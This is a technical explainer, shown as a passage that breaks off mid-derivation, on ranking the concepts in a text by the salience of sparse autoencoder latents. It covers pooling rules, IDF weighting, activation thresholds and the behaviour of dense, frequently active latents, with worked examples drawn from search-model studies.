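# Ranking the concepts in a text by the salience of sparse autoencoder latents

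## What does it mean to rank the concepts in a text?

A language model turns a text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that carry information about the text but cannot be read directly by people. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts such a vector into a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry in the longer vector is called a latent, and its value on a text is its activation. A language model can usually write a short label for a latent from examples of texts on which it is active. Ranking the concepts in a text means scoring each active latent by its importance in that text and listing the labels in order of score. Researchers use these lists to explain why a search system returned a passage and to compare large collections of text.

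Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, made lists of this kind for SimLM, a model that turns passages into vectors for search. One of their passages comes from a web page about the 1960s. The title mentions news, technology, fashion and popular culture, but the body is nearly all prices: an average income of $5,315 in 1960 and $8,540 in 1969, a new house at $12,700 rising to $15,500, and $100 of 1960 money worth $679.09 in 2005. These five latents came out on top (the paper itself prints the second label cut short):

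| Label | Latent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" | 8983 | 5.80 |
| "Contexts of income-related financial and economic" | 21047 | 1.62 |
| "1960s-70s cultural and fashion evolution" | 20216 | 1.58 |
| "Economic inflation definition and causes" | 1119 | 1.44 |
| "Salary trend reports with comparative yearly analysis" | 24152 | 1.35 |

Someone who hadn't read the passage could guess its subject fairly well from this ranking. The fashion latent presumably ranks third because of the title, since the body doesn't mention clothes. Each score is the latent's activation multiplied by its inverse document frequency (IDF), a weight that is larger for latents active on few texts.

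### From neurons to latents

An SAE adds a step, but the 768 entries of SimLM's vector are hard to label directly because single units of a neural network rarely stand for one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things like this are called polysemantic. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, but the overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts occur at once.

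Bricken and colleagues tried to get readable neurons by training a model without superposition, but came to think the approach unworkable. In their toy example, a single neuron either fires or stays silent, and there are four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires in two situations, and so is ambiguous, even without superposition. They therefore left the model as it was and decomposed its activity afterwards.

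Park and colleagues tested the shortcut on SimLM with an intrusion test. They gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated one unit and one passage that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 46% of the time when the units were raw entries of the vector and 86% when they were SAE latents, compared with 10% for random guessing. Their explanation is that search models of this type compare vectors by cosine similarity, which stays the same if all the vectors are rotated together, so nothing in training pushes a concept to line up with one entry.

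Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) still found support for using neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that suffice to reproduce a behaviour, and found that about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B nearly sufficed for subject-verb agreement, a circuit as compact as SAE latents gave. But they took these neurons from a point inside the network's blocks where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the individual axes a special role. Circuits built from the blocks' outputs, where the axes have no such role, were about a hundred times larger. SimLM's embedding seems closer to the latter case. A compact circuit also doesn't show that its individual units can be labelled.

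### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a dense vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in most designs, small ones too. Each latent's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's vector space, and its activation $z_i$ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. Park and colleagues set $m = 32d$, which gives 24,576 latents for SimLM's 768-dimensional vectors.

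Training aims mainly for a small reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. With so many latents, countless solutions can meet that goal, and most are hard to interpret, so training also requires sparsity. The intuition, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give in *Position*, is that a collection of texts may span a great many concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few.

The original recipe, which Bricken and colleagues followed, adds an L1 penalty $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ to the error. This penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so it shrinks values that ought to be large. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, note that training can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activations smaller and the decoder columns longer. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder column at length one,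 which Park and colleagues do by rescaling the columns at every training step. Equal lengths also matter for ranking. If one latent's column were ten times as long as another's, the same activation would contribute ten times as much to the vector, and sorting by activation would make little sense.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input, so a two-word greeting has as many active latents as a dense paragraph. BatchTopK, the variant that Park's group chose, instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. With their batch of 4,096 vectors and $k = 32$, it keeps 131,072 activations, and a passage rich in content can have more than 32 of them. In a BatchTopK SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained on token vectors, some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80.

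### What "active" means

BatchTopK has an awkward consequence once training is over, because whether a latent is active on a text would depend on which other texts happened to share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold $\theta$. They record the smallest surviving activation in each of a number of batches and average these minima. Writing $\tilde{z}_i$ for the value before the cut, the rule, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in the same form, is

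$$z_i = \tilde{z}_i \ \text{ if } \tilde{z}_i > \theta, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Park and colleagues compute the threshold slightly differently, as the mean of the $k$-th largest activation over the whole data set. Under either rule, a latent whose activation is just below the threshold is left off the list.

The cutoff for counting a latent as active also depends on the design of the SAE. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU, an activation function that learns a separate threshold for each latent, whereas BatchTopK uses one threshold for all latents. In the experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the BatchTopK threshold fell as the average number of active latents rose, as expected, but the JumpReLU thresholds went up. So "latent 8983 is active on this passage" is a claim about one SAE at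 one setting, and so is any count of the texts on which a latent is active, including the counts used to compute IDF.

### One vector per token or one per text

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce a vector for each. A token SAE is trained on these vectors. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one with 65,536 latents, trained on the fiftieth layer of Llama 3.3 70B. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs trained on the last layer of search models, with 32,768 latents each, of which 16 are active on each token.

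An embedding SAE trains on one vector per text. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and Ye (2024) trained an early one on the embeddings of more than 420,000 abstracts in computer science and astronomy. Park's SAE is also an embedding SAE, trained on about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO, a standard collection for search research.

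With an embedding SAE, the language model has already condensed the passage, so each latent has a single number, but that number doesn't show which words produced it. A token SAE keeps that information, but at 16 latents per token, a 100-token passage yields up to 1,600 activations, which the researcher then has to combine.

### Reading a model and reading data

A ranked list can show either what a model represents when it processes the text or what the text itself contains, with the model serving as an instrument. Jiang and colleagues do the latter and call the instrument a "reader" model. A single reader with its SAE can analyse texts from any source, including the output of other language models.

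A list that describes a text wrongly can still be a useful description of the model. Park and colleagues examined the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", for which SimLM's first thousand results did not include the correct passage, about viruses. The second-highest latent on the query was labelled "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle", although the query mentions neither immunity nor stress. The same latent was high on an incorrect passage about immune defence that SimLM ranked near the top, and Park and colleagues think this shared latent partly explains the failure.

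Reading data this way also seems less likely to repeat the disappointing results SAEs have had elsewhere. Peng and colleagues observe that SAEs lost to simpler methods on tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text mentions a basketball player. They argue that SAEs do better on tasks where nobody can name the concept beforehand. Listing the concepts in an unfamiliar passage is a task of the second kind, though this alone is no evidence that the list is in the right order.

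### The steps

Whichever question one asks, the procedure is more or less the same.

1. Encode the text: run it through the language model, pass the resulting vector or vectors through the SAE, and set everything below the threshold to zero.
2. Combine the activations over tokens, so that each latent has one number for the text. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum and Clavié and colleagues the sum. An embedding SAE needs no such step.
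3. Weight the numbers. Park and colleagues multiply by IDF for their lists, while Clavié and colleagues, whose aim is search, take square roots and apply BM25, a classical search formula that includes IDF.
4. Sort the latents by the result.
5. Cut the list off. Five entries suit a human reader. For their search index, Park and colleagues keep up to 24 latents per passage in an economical version and up to 65 in a more accurate one.
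6. Attach the labels. Each latent has one label, written beforehand, which stays the same on every text.

In symbols, if $z_{t,i}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the score in the simplest case is

$$s_i = w_i \cdot \operatorname{pool}_t\,(z_{t,i})$$

Because the labels come last, a latent with the wrong label can still rank in the right place. The position of the cut-off does affect the ranking. Park's index keeps only the most strongly activated latents of each passage before applying the weights, so it can drop a latent that has a weak activation but a large weight.

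### Three meanings of "salient"

The score is supposed to measure how salient a concept is, but "salient" can mean at least three things. A latent may be strongly active on this text. It may be distinctive, meaning that it is active on this text and few others. Or it may be consequential, meaning that changing it would change what the model does next.

Ranking the concepts in the 1960s passage by strength gives a different order from ranking them by distinctiveness. Before weighting, latent 8033, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", had an activation of 4.94, and latent 8983, about benchmarks of 1960, had 0.90. After weighting, 8033 fell to zero and 8983 rose to 5.80. Both orders are calculated correctly. SimLM's vector for the passage contains a large amount of the "definitions" direction, but so do its vectors for many other passages.

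A latent's effect on the model's output has to be measured separately. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave latents of the Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score is high when the tokens that most activate a latent match the tokens its decoder direction points towards. The output score is high when raising the latent's activation on a neutral prompt makes the tokens its decoder direction points towards more likely. One latent in layer 8 activated strongly on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and raising its activation produced fluent sentences about hair. Across 100 random latents per layer, latents rarely scored high on both measures. The high input scores were in the early layers and the high output scores in the late layers.

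These scores describe a latent's general behaviour on a fixed prompt, so they do not rank the concepts in a particular passage. They do mean that one cannot safely infer a latent's effect on the output from its activation. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore keeps two descriptions of each latent, one of what activates it and one of what it does to the output, and tests the second by intervention.

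For a single text, the usual tool is attribution, an estimate of how much each unit contributed to the output. In its simplest form it multiplies activation by gradient:

$$a_i = z_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $m$ is a number taken from the output. Arora and colleagues, who use a refined version of this product, set $m$ to the difference between the model's scores for a verb's singular and plural forms. A latent with an activation of 5 and a gradient of zero gets no attribution, while a weakly active latent with a steep gradient can rank first. In a search model, the natural choice for $m$ is the similarity between a query and a passage. The top-ranked latent can then change with the query, while the passage's activations and IDF weights stay the same.

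## How do activations on many tokens become one score per latent?

A token SAE turns a passage into a grid of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each latent. Ranking the latents requires a single number per column, and pooling is the rule that produces it. There are four simple choices. In a passage of $n$ tokens, where $z_{t,i}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$, they are:

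| Rule | Formula | What raises a latent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t z_{t,i}$ | Activity on many tokens, strong activity, or both |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_{t,i}$ | The same, per token of text |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_{t,i}$ | One strong activation anywhere |
| Count | number of $t$ with $z_{t,i} > 0$ | Activity on many tokens, however weak |

Suppose a passage has eight tokens and three active latents. A generic latent has activation 1 on all eight tokens, a topical latent has activation 2 on three tokens, and a single-word latent has activation 5 on one token.

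| Latent | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Topical | 6 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 |
| Single-word | 5 | 0.625 | 5 | 1 |

Sorting by sum puts the generic latent first and the single-word latent last. Sorting by maximum, before any weighting, reverses that order. On a single passage, the mean always gives the same order as the sum, because it divides every latent's sum by the same number. The topical latent, probably the one a reader would most like to see, comes second under all four rules.

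Strength and frequency differ enough that some researchers use both. To find latents connected with toxic language, *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) runs a string of profane and derogatory words through an SAE. It then picks the five latents with the highest activations and, separately, the ten active on the most tokens.

### Why search systems tend to sum

Clavié and colleagues sum each latent's activations across a text's tokens. They also tried taking the maximum and report that it made search slightly but consistently worse, though they give no figures. They argue that repeated weak activations are evidence of what a text is about, and that taking the maximum discards this evidence.

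Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, also sum each latent's activations, but over image patches instead of tokens. Their vision model divides each image into 729 patches. They call the sum mathematically equivalent to term frequency, the number of times a word occurs in a document. That seems too strong, because each occurrence of a word adds exactly one to its frequency, whereas an activation might add 0.2 or 5. The literal equivalent would be the number of patches where the latent is active. Clavié and colleagues acknowledge this difference and take square roots after summing because of it. The square root compresses large sums but doesn't change the ranking of latents within a passage.

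The history of SPLADE supports the opposite conclusion. SPLADE is a search model that gives each text weights over ordinary vocabulary words. According to *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025), it first summed log-compressed weights over the tokens, and a later version switched to the maximum. *CASPER* (2025), a method for searching scientific papers, accepts that the maximum works better for words but sums for research concepts. The paper argues that one strong activation is enough to show that a word matters, while a concept matters to a paper if it stays significant throughout.

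Training may explain why SPLADE and SAEs work better with different pooling rules. SPLADE's training includes the pooling step, so its token weights can adapt to the rule used. An SAE is trained to reconstruct one token's vector at a time, without any pooling. Given CASPER's argument, using one rule for all latents may also be a compromise. Clavié and colleagues used a language model to sort their latents and found that about a third respond to particular words and most of the others to broad topics. A mixed rule like CASPER's would be worth trying on these latents.

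### Present or absent

When Jiang and colleagues use latents to label data, they binarise each latent's maximum activation, replacing every positive value with 1, because they want to know whether a document contains a concept at all. After binarising at zero, the sum, mean, maximum and count all give the same result, because activations are never negative and so all four are positive for exactly the same latents.

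To compare two collections of text, they use a slightly stricter criterion, counting a document towards a latent's frequency only if the latent is active on more than one token. In the eight-token example, this would exclude the single-word latent and keep the other two.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) sum each latent's activations across tokens and set the latent to 1 if the sum exceeds 1. All three sums in the example exceed 1, so the latents tie. Binarised values can show which concepts are common across many documents, but they can't rank the concepts within one document.

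Gallifant and colleagues compared this rule with one that keeps only the 20 or 50 strongest latents on each token before summing. They tested both on classification tasks, such as detecting toxic text or attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Keeping only the strongest latents sometimes did better, usually by a small margin, but they chose summing and binarising because it needs less computation.

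### Comparisons with reading only the last token

Other researchers have compared taking the maximum with skipping pooling and using only the last token. In most text-generating models, each token's vector can draw on all the tokens before it, so the last token's vector can summarize the passage. Researchers usually test these methods by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations.

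*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on the model's ordinary vectors at the last token. SAE probes that also read only the last token outperformed the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over all tokens did so on 19.6%, but they could use the whole text while the ordinary probes could not. When the comparison included a non-SAE probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from reading more tokens rather than from the SAE. This still supports pooling, though it doesn't show that the maximum is better than the sum.

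Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, ran a similar comparison on a version of GPT-4o, using an SAE with about half a million latents. They found that taking the maximum over tokens was crucial to the performance of SAE probes for detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the maximum did worse than the last token alone. They suspect that the last token contains most of the information about sentiment, so the others mainly add noise.

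Taking the maximum across tokens lowered performance on the model's raw vectors. This makes sense because a single entry of a raw vector rarely stands for one concept, so its largest value usually doesn't mark where a concept is strongest, as the largest value of an SAE latent does.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also found that the best rule varied by subject. It looked for environmental, social and governance content using a model's vectors without an SAE. Using the last token worked best for environmental content. Taking the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance content, perhaps because those tasks depend on a few strong signals that an average would dilute.

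These results transfer only partly to ranked lists. A probe learns a separate weight for every latent, so it can give little weight to a generic latent with a large sum, but a reader looking at the five highest scores may still see that latent among them. The comparison by Clavié and colleagues is the closest of those described here because their search method does not learn weights from labelled examples, but they measured search results, not the quality of a list.

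### What happens as passages get longer

Suppose the eight-token passage gains eight more tokens on an unrelated subject. The generic latent is active on these too, so its sum rises to 16, while the topical and single-word latents stay at 6 and 5. Summing therefore increases the lead of generic latents as more off-topic text is added. Taking the mean doesn't change the order. It only makes scores from passages of different lengths easier to compare, which is also the purpose of the length correction in BM25.

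With the maximum, the three latents keep their scores of 1, 2 and 5 as the passage gets longer, but every added token is another chance for some new latent to have one high activation. Latents that each respond to a single word can therefore fill the top of a long passage's list.

Thresholds also become easier to pass as the number of tokens grows. Under the rule Gallifant and colleagues use, a latent with an activation of only 0.1 on each token passes the threshold at the eleventh token.

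The number of active latents also grows, though more slowly than the number of tokens. Han and colleagues allow 16 active latents per patch, which makes 11,664 activations over 729 patches. Because many patches activate the same latents, only about 3,133 different ones are active on an image, or 17% of the SAE's 18,432. If they had allowed many more per patch, almost every latent would have been active on almost every image. When they raised the number to 128 in a smaller SAE, the share of bird photographs with a correct top search result fell from 51% to 4%.

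### Tokens that carry no content

Many models place a beginning-of-sequence token before every text. It has no content, but the vector at that position can be enormous. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found 62 latents in Llama 3.1 8B that fire almost exclusively on this token. The decoder columns have length one, so the SAE needs large activations to reconstruct a huge vector. If pooling includes the first position, such latents could therefore rank first for every passage with the maximum, and often with the sum.

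Labels for these latents would mean little anyway, because only 3% of the 62 reappeared when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start.

Leaving out the first position helps with some models much more than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduces the share of variation among the model's vectors that lies along a single direction from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, that share stays at 99.7%. For models like Qwen, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction from the vectors before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Most of their experiments use middle layers, and they describe the final layer of only one model, Pythia 1.4B. The dominant direction was much weaker there, so SAEs on the last layer, like those of Clavié and colleagues, may suffer less from this problem.

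Punctuation is harder to handle. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was fairly good at telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, but it seemed to fire mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe on the last token could rely on this incidental formatting difference. Pooling over all tokens would remove the dependence on the final character, but a punctuation latent would then be active on nearly every passage. Skipping punctuation risks losing information, since Tillman and Mossing cite earlier evidence that models gather a sentence's sentiment at its punctuation marks.

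### When the model has already pooled

An embedding SAE needs none of these rules because the search model does the pooling. The researcher can't change the pooling rule without changing that model.

It matters that pooling now comes before the SAE and not after it. Suppose a search model forms its text vector by averaging its token vectors, and that the same SAE could read both kinds of vector. With $\tilde{z}_{t,i}$ again standing for the value before the threshold, the two procedures give

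$$\text{encode, then average: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \sigma(\tilde{z}_{t,i}), \qquad \text{average, then encode: } \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \tilde{z}_{t,i}\Big).$$

Suppose the single-word latent has a value of 5 on its one token and −1 on the other seven. If the SAE encodes first, the negative values become zero and the average is 0.625. If the model averages first, the result is −0.25, and the latent disappears from the list. An embedding SAE of this kind would tend to miss concepts that a passage mentions only once, unless the search model had learned to preserve them.

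### Cutting the list

Han and colleagues keep the 16 latents with the largest sums, out of roughly 3,133 active on an image. They regard most of the others as noise, firing by chance on a few patches. Keeping only 16 also reduces the index to 96 bytes per image.

They argue that the same cut-off suppresses generic latents, because after it is applied, search works about equally well with BM25 and with unweighted dot-product scoring. But a cut-off by sum should favor generic latents. In the eight-token example, keeping the top two by sum keeps the generic latent and drops the single-word one. Their own counts, taken after the cut-off, still include latents that are active on more than half of the images. These make up 0.25% to 1.83% of the active latents, depending on the dataset, so the similar search results don't show that the cut-off removed the generic latents.

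A list for human readers doesn't require keeping an index small, so all the latents can be weighted before any are dropped. Shortening the list to five or ten entries afterward doesn't change their order. Park's index drops latents before weighting, so it can lose one that would have ranked high. If the single-word latent in the example represented the name of a rare disease, a high IDF weight could have moved it from last place to first, but not if it had already been dropped.

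## Why do frequently active latents crowd the top of the list?

Some words occur in almost every English text and most occur in very few. Zipf's law describes this pattern. If one sorts the words of a large collection from most to least common, the frequency of the word at rank $r$ is roughly

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{s}}, \qquad s \approx 1$$

With $s = 1$, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. George Kingsley Zipf described the pattern in the 1930s, though *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it to a 1916 publication by Estoup. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope $-s$, and a steeper line means that fewer words account for more of the text. According to *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026), the codes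 that image-compression models learn also show this pattern.

SAE latents also vary widely in how often they are active. Park and colleagues counted the MS MARCO passages on which each of their latents was active and found a heavy tail, with a few latents active on very many passages and many latents active on few. The frequent latents tended to have abstract labels, and the rare ones tended to have specific labels.

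The published scores show roughly how much latents vary in frequency. Dividing a latent's weighted score by its raw activation gives its IDF, which is the logarithm of the total number of passages divided by the number on which the latent is active. The latent's frequency follows from that. Latent 8983, about financial benchmarks of 1960, is active on about 0.16% of passages. Latent 3486, "Fact-based encyclopedic descriptive prose", is active on about 17%, and latent 8033, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", on 99.9% or more. The average latent in the smaller of Park's two search indexes is active on about 0.2% of passages.

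### The saturated head

Clavié and colleagues plotted latent frequencies for a token SAE on Nomic, a search model, again over MS MARCO. The curve is roughly Zipfian, but it begins with a group of saturated latents, which are active almost everywhere, and then falls less steeply than the curve for words.

Some of this saturation follows from counting by document. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens, scattered at random, the chance that it is active somewhere in a 100-token passage is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. At 10% of tokens, the chance is above 99.99%. Real activations come in clusters, which lowers these figures, but a latent that is active on a moderate share of tokens can still appear in nearly every passage.

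SPLADE, which weights ordinary words, does not have such a group of very frequent terms at the top. Clavié and colleagues attribute the difference to its training, which includes an explicit penalty for using too many terms. The usual penalty approximates the computation a search needs, so a term that occurs in every text increases it substantially. An SAE's sparsity rule only limits how many latents are active at once, so it does not penalize filling one of the 16 places with the same latent on every token.

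Han and colleagues fitted a power law to the latents in each of seven image collections and obtained exponents between 1.20 and 2.32, all higher than the exponent of about 1 for words. The fits had $R^2$ values between 0.917 and 0.973, but these are limited evidence of a true power law because other skewed distributions also look nearly straight on logarithmic axes. The exponents may be high because each collection covers a single subject, such as birds or food, and because Han's group counted only the 16 latents with the largest sums on each image.

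For ranking, the exact frequency distribution matters less than how many latents are very frequent. On average, about 0.8% of the active latents occurred on more than half of the images. In a collection with 1,000 active latents, that would be eight latents, and they would fill more than four of the 16 places on an average image.

### Common words, kinds of prose, and position

A frequently active latent may respond to common words. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes one in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B that fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the", "in" and "a". Nearly every English passage contains some of these words, so the latent will be active whatever the passage is about.

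Latents for abstract kinds of prose are different, because no particular word activates them. Park's lists include "Informative and descriptive prose across topics" as well as the "definitions" and "encyclopedic" latents. MS MARCO consists largely of web passages that answer questions, and much of that writing is explanatory, so these latents might well be rarer in a collection of novels. The labels also shouldn't be taken too literally. A latent with almost the same label as 8033 appears in the list for a passage that doesn't define anything and seems to be a set of links, including "How to cure bad sunburn on your forehead".

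The same list contains two latents for format, labelled "Numbered listicle advice articles with practical guidance" and "Standardized medical treatment listing format". Token SAEs also have latents for position, such as one that is active at the beginning of each sentence and therefore in every passage. An embedding SAE has no token positions, so its generic latents are more likely to concern style or format.

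When Clavié and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sort all their latents, they used a different classification, with three categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical: one word, whatever the context | About a third | "bridge", as in "Covered Bridge" and "Mount Hope Bridge" |
| Narrow semantic: synonyms and paraphrases of one idea | About 10% | "buy a Treasury bill", "satisfied with your purchase" |
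| Broad topical: different words from one subject area | The rest | "prehistoric times", "archaeological park", "ancient Egyptians" |

They reviewed 500 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. But the scheme has no category for position, format or style, so a latent of that kind is either put in one of the three existing categories or goes unrecognised. The census also counts each latent once, however often it is active. The most frequent 1% of the vocabulary is only about 327 latents, so these could be quite different from the rest without changing the percentages much.

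### What dense latents encode

Sun and colleagues studied dense latents, which they define as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They used SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents per layer. Earlier researchers had suspected that dense latents were by-products of training and had tried to remove them with extra penalties.

To test this suspicion, Sun's group trained an SAE on layer 25 and found the subspace that its dense latents spanned, meaning all the directions that can be built by combining theirs. They deleted that subspace from the model's vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. Very few dense latents appeared. When they deleted the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared much as before. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. Something in the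 model's own vectors therefore causes them.

Many frequently active latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If that quantity is rarely near zero, one member of the pair will be active on almost every token. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a nearly opposite partner.

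Sun and colleagues then sorted dense latents into six classes, each with its own test:

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the beginning |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current stretch of text | Pushing the model along the latent's direction and judging what it writes |
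| Nullspace | Parts of the vector with little direct effect on which token comes next | Overlap with those parts, then removal of the latent's direction |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Whether at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | How well the part of speech predicts activity |
| PCA | The direction in which the model's vectors vary most | Similarity to that direction |

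Some of these latents have effects that are hard to guess from the text. Removing the direction of one nullspace latent in layer 25 greatly changed the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The latent seems to help regulate the model's confidence. Alphabet latents made up 20% of the dense latents in that layer, but they were dense only at the end of the network, where the model prepares its output.

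The context-binding latents matter most for a ranked list. In layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009 form an opposite pair. In one text, 7541 was active on facts about casinos and 2009 on a search for a buyer. In another, 7541 was active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text while they pushed it towards one of the two latents, and a second language model judged which latent's earlier examples the continuation resembled. The judge called 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. The latents may therefore work as temporary markers whose meaning depends on the text, though Sun and colleagues could not rule out that they represent a general property too abstract to describe.

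The labels changed in the same way. A language model given examples from a single text described latent 7541 as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series" or "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". When the examples came from several texts, it wrote "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". That label is much like Park's abstract labels, which a language model wrote from the 30 passages that most activated each latent. Some of Park's labels may therefore be abstract only because the labelling model found little in common among the passages.

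The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Frequently active latents can also be hard to interpret outside language models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, found almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency band.

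### Frequency alone is not enough

A latent that is active on every text will appear in every list, but not necessarily near the top. An unweighted list from an embedding SAE ranks latents only by their activation on the text. On the 1960s passage, latent 8033 had an activation of 4.94, far higher than any other latent Park and colleagues show. Latent 3486, which is also generic and is active on about one passage in six, had an activation of only 0.56, lower than that of the latent for benchmarks of 1960.

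Park and colleagues write that abstract latents dominate the unweighted ranking, but among the five latents they list for this passage, only one generic latent ranks above the most relevant latent. Frequency affects the ranking more directly in a token SAE with sum pooling, as with the generic latent in the eight-token example.

The definition of an SAE doesn't tie how often a latent is active to how strongly it activates. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial vectors for testing SAEs and sets frequency and strength separately. Its base probabilities range from 0.05% to 40% of samples, while average strength ranges only from 4 to 5. If real latents behaved like this, sorting by activation in an embedding SAE would only slightly favor frequent ones. The large activation of 8033 needs a separate explanation.

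### Does reconstruction training favour generic latents?

A plausible explanation is that an SAE learns to rebuild vectors, and it can reduce its error on many texts at once by using a latent to represent something most texts share. No experiment described here tests this on a search model, but simple arithmetic supports part of it.

Suppose a latent is active on a share $p$ of texts, with mean activation $\mu$ and variance $v$ when active, and its direction is at right angles to the others. If the SAE lacked this latent but could adjust its constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to compensate, the average squared error would rise by

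$$p\,v + p(1-p)\,\mu^2$$

If we ignore the variance, a latent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's highest frequency and a strength of 5 scores 6.0 by this measure. One with their lowest frequency and a strength of 4 scores 0.008, about 750 times less. Training therefore favors learning the frequent latent much more strongly.

However, the incentive doesn't keep growing. At $p = 1$ the second term vanishes, because the offset can supply anything that is the same in every text. A latent that is always active is useful only insofar as its strength varies. The simple explanation that generic latents carry what all texts have in common therefore fails for the most frequent latents.

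*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) derives a related theoretical result. If the error on each feature falls as a power $\beta$ of the number of latents assigned to it, the best allocation gives a feature with frequency $p_i$ a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta = 1$, a feature 100 times as frequent gets ten times as many latents. This confirms that frequent content matters more to the error, but if many latents split one frequent feature, each may be active only rarely.

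Sun's results also partly support the explanation. If dense latents existed simply to reconstruct the largest variations among the model's vectors, they would lie along the few directions in which the vectors vary most. One pair of opposite latents consistently reconstructed most of the first such direction, but the other dense latents had no large share even in the top five directions.

Latent 8033 may have the more specific role of distinguishing queries from passages, as Park's SAE was trained on both. Park estimates the computation a search requires by multiplying the share of queries with each latent by the share of passages with it, then summing over all latents. The total is 0.11 for the smaller index, so if that index includes 8033 for nearly every passage, the latent can be active on at most about 11% of queries.

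The size of its activation may also be partly arbitrary. Write $d_i$ for the decoder column of a latent that is active on every text. For any constant $c$,

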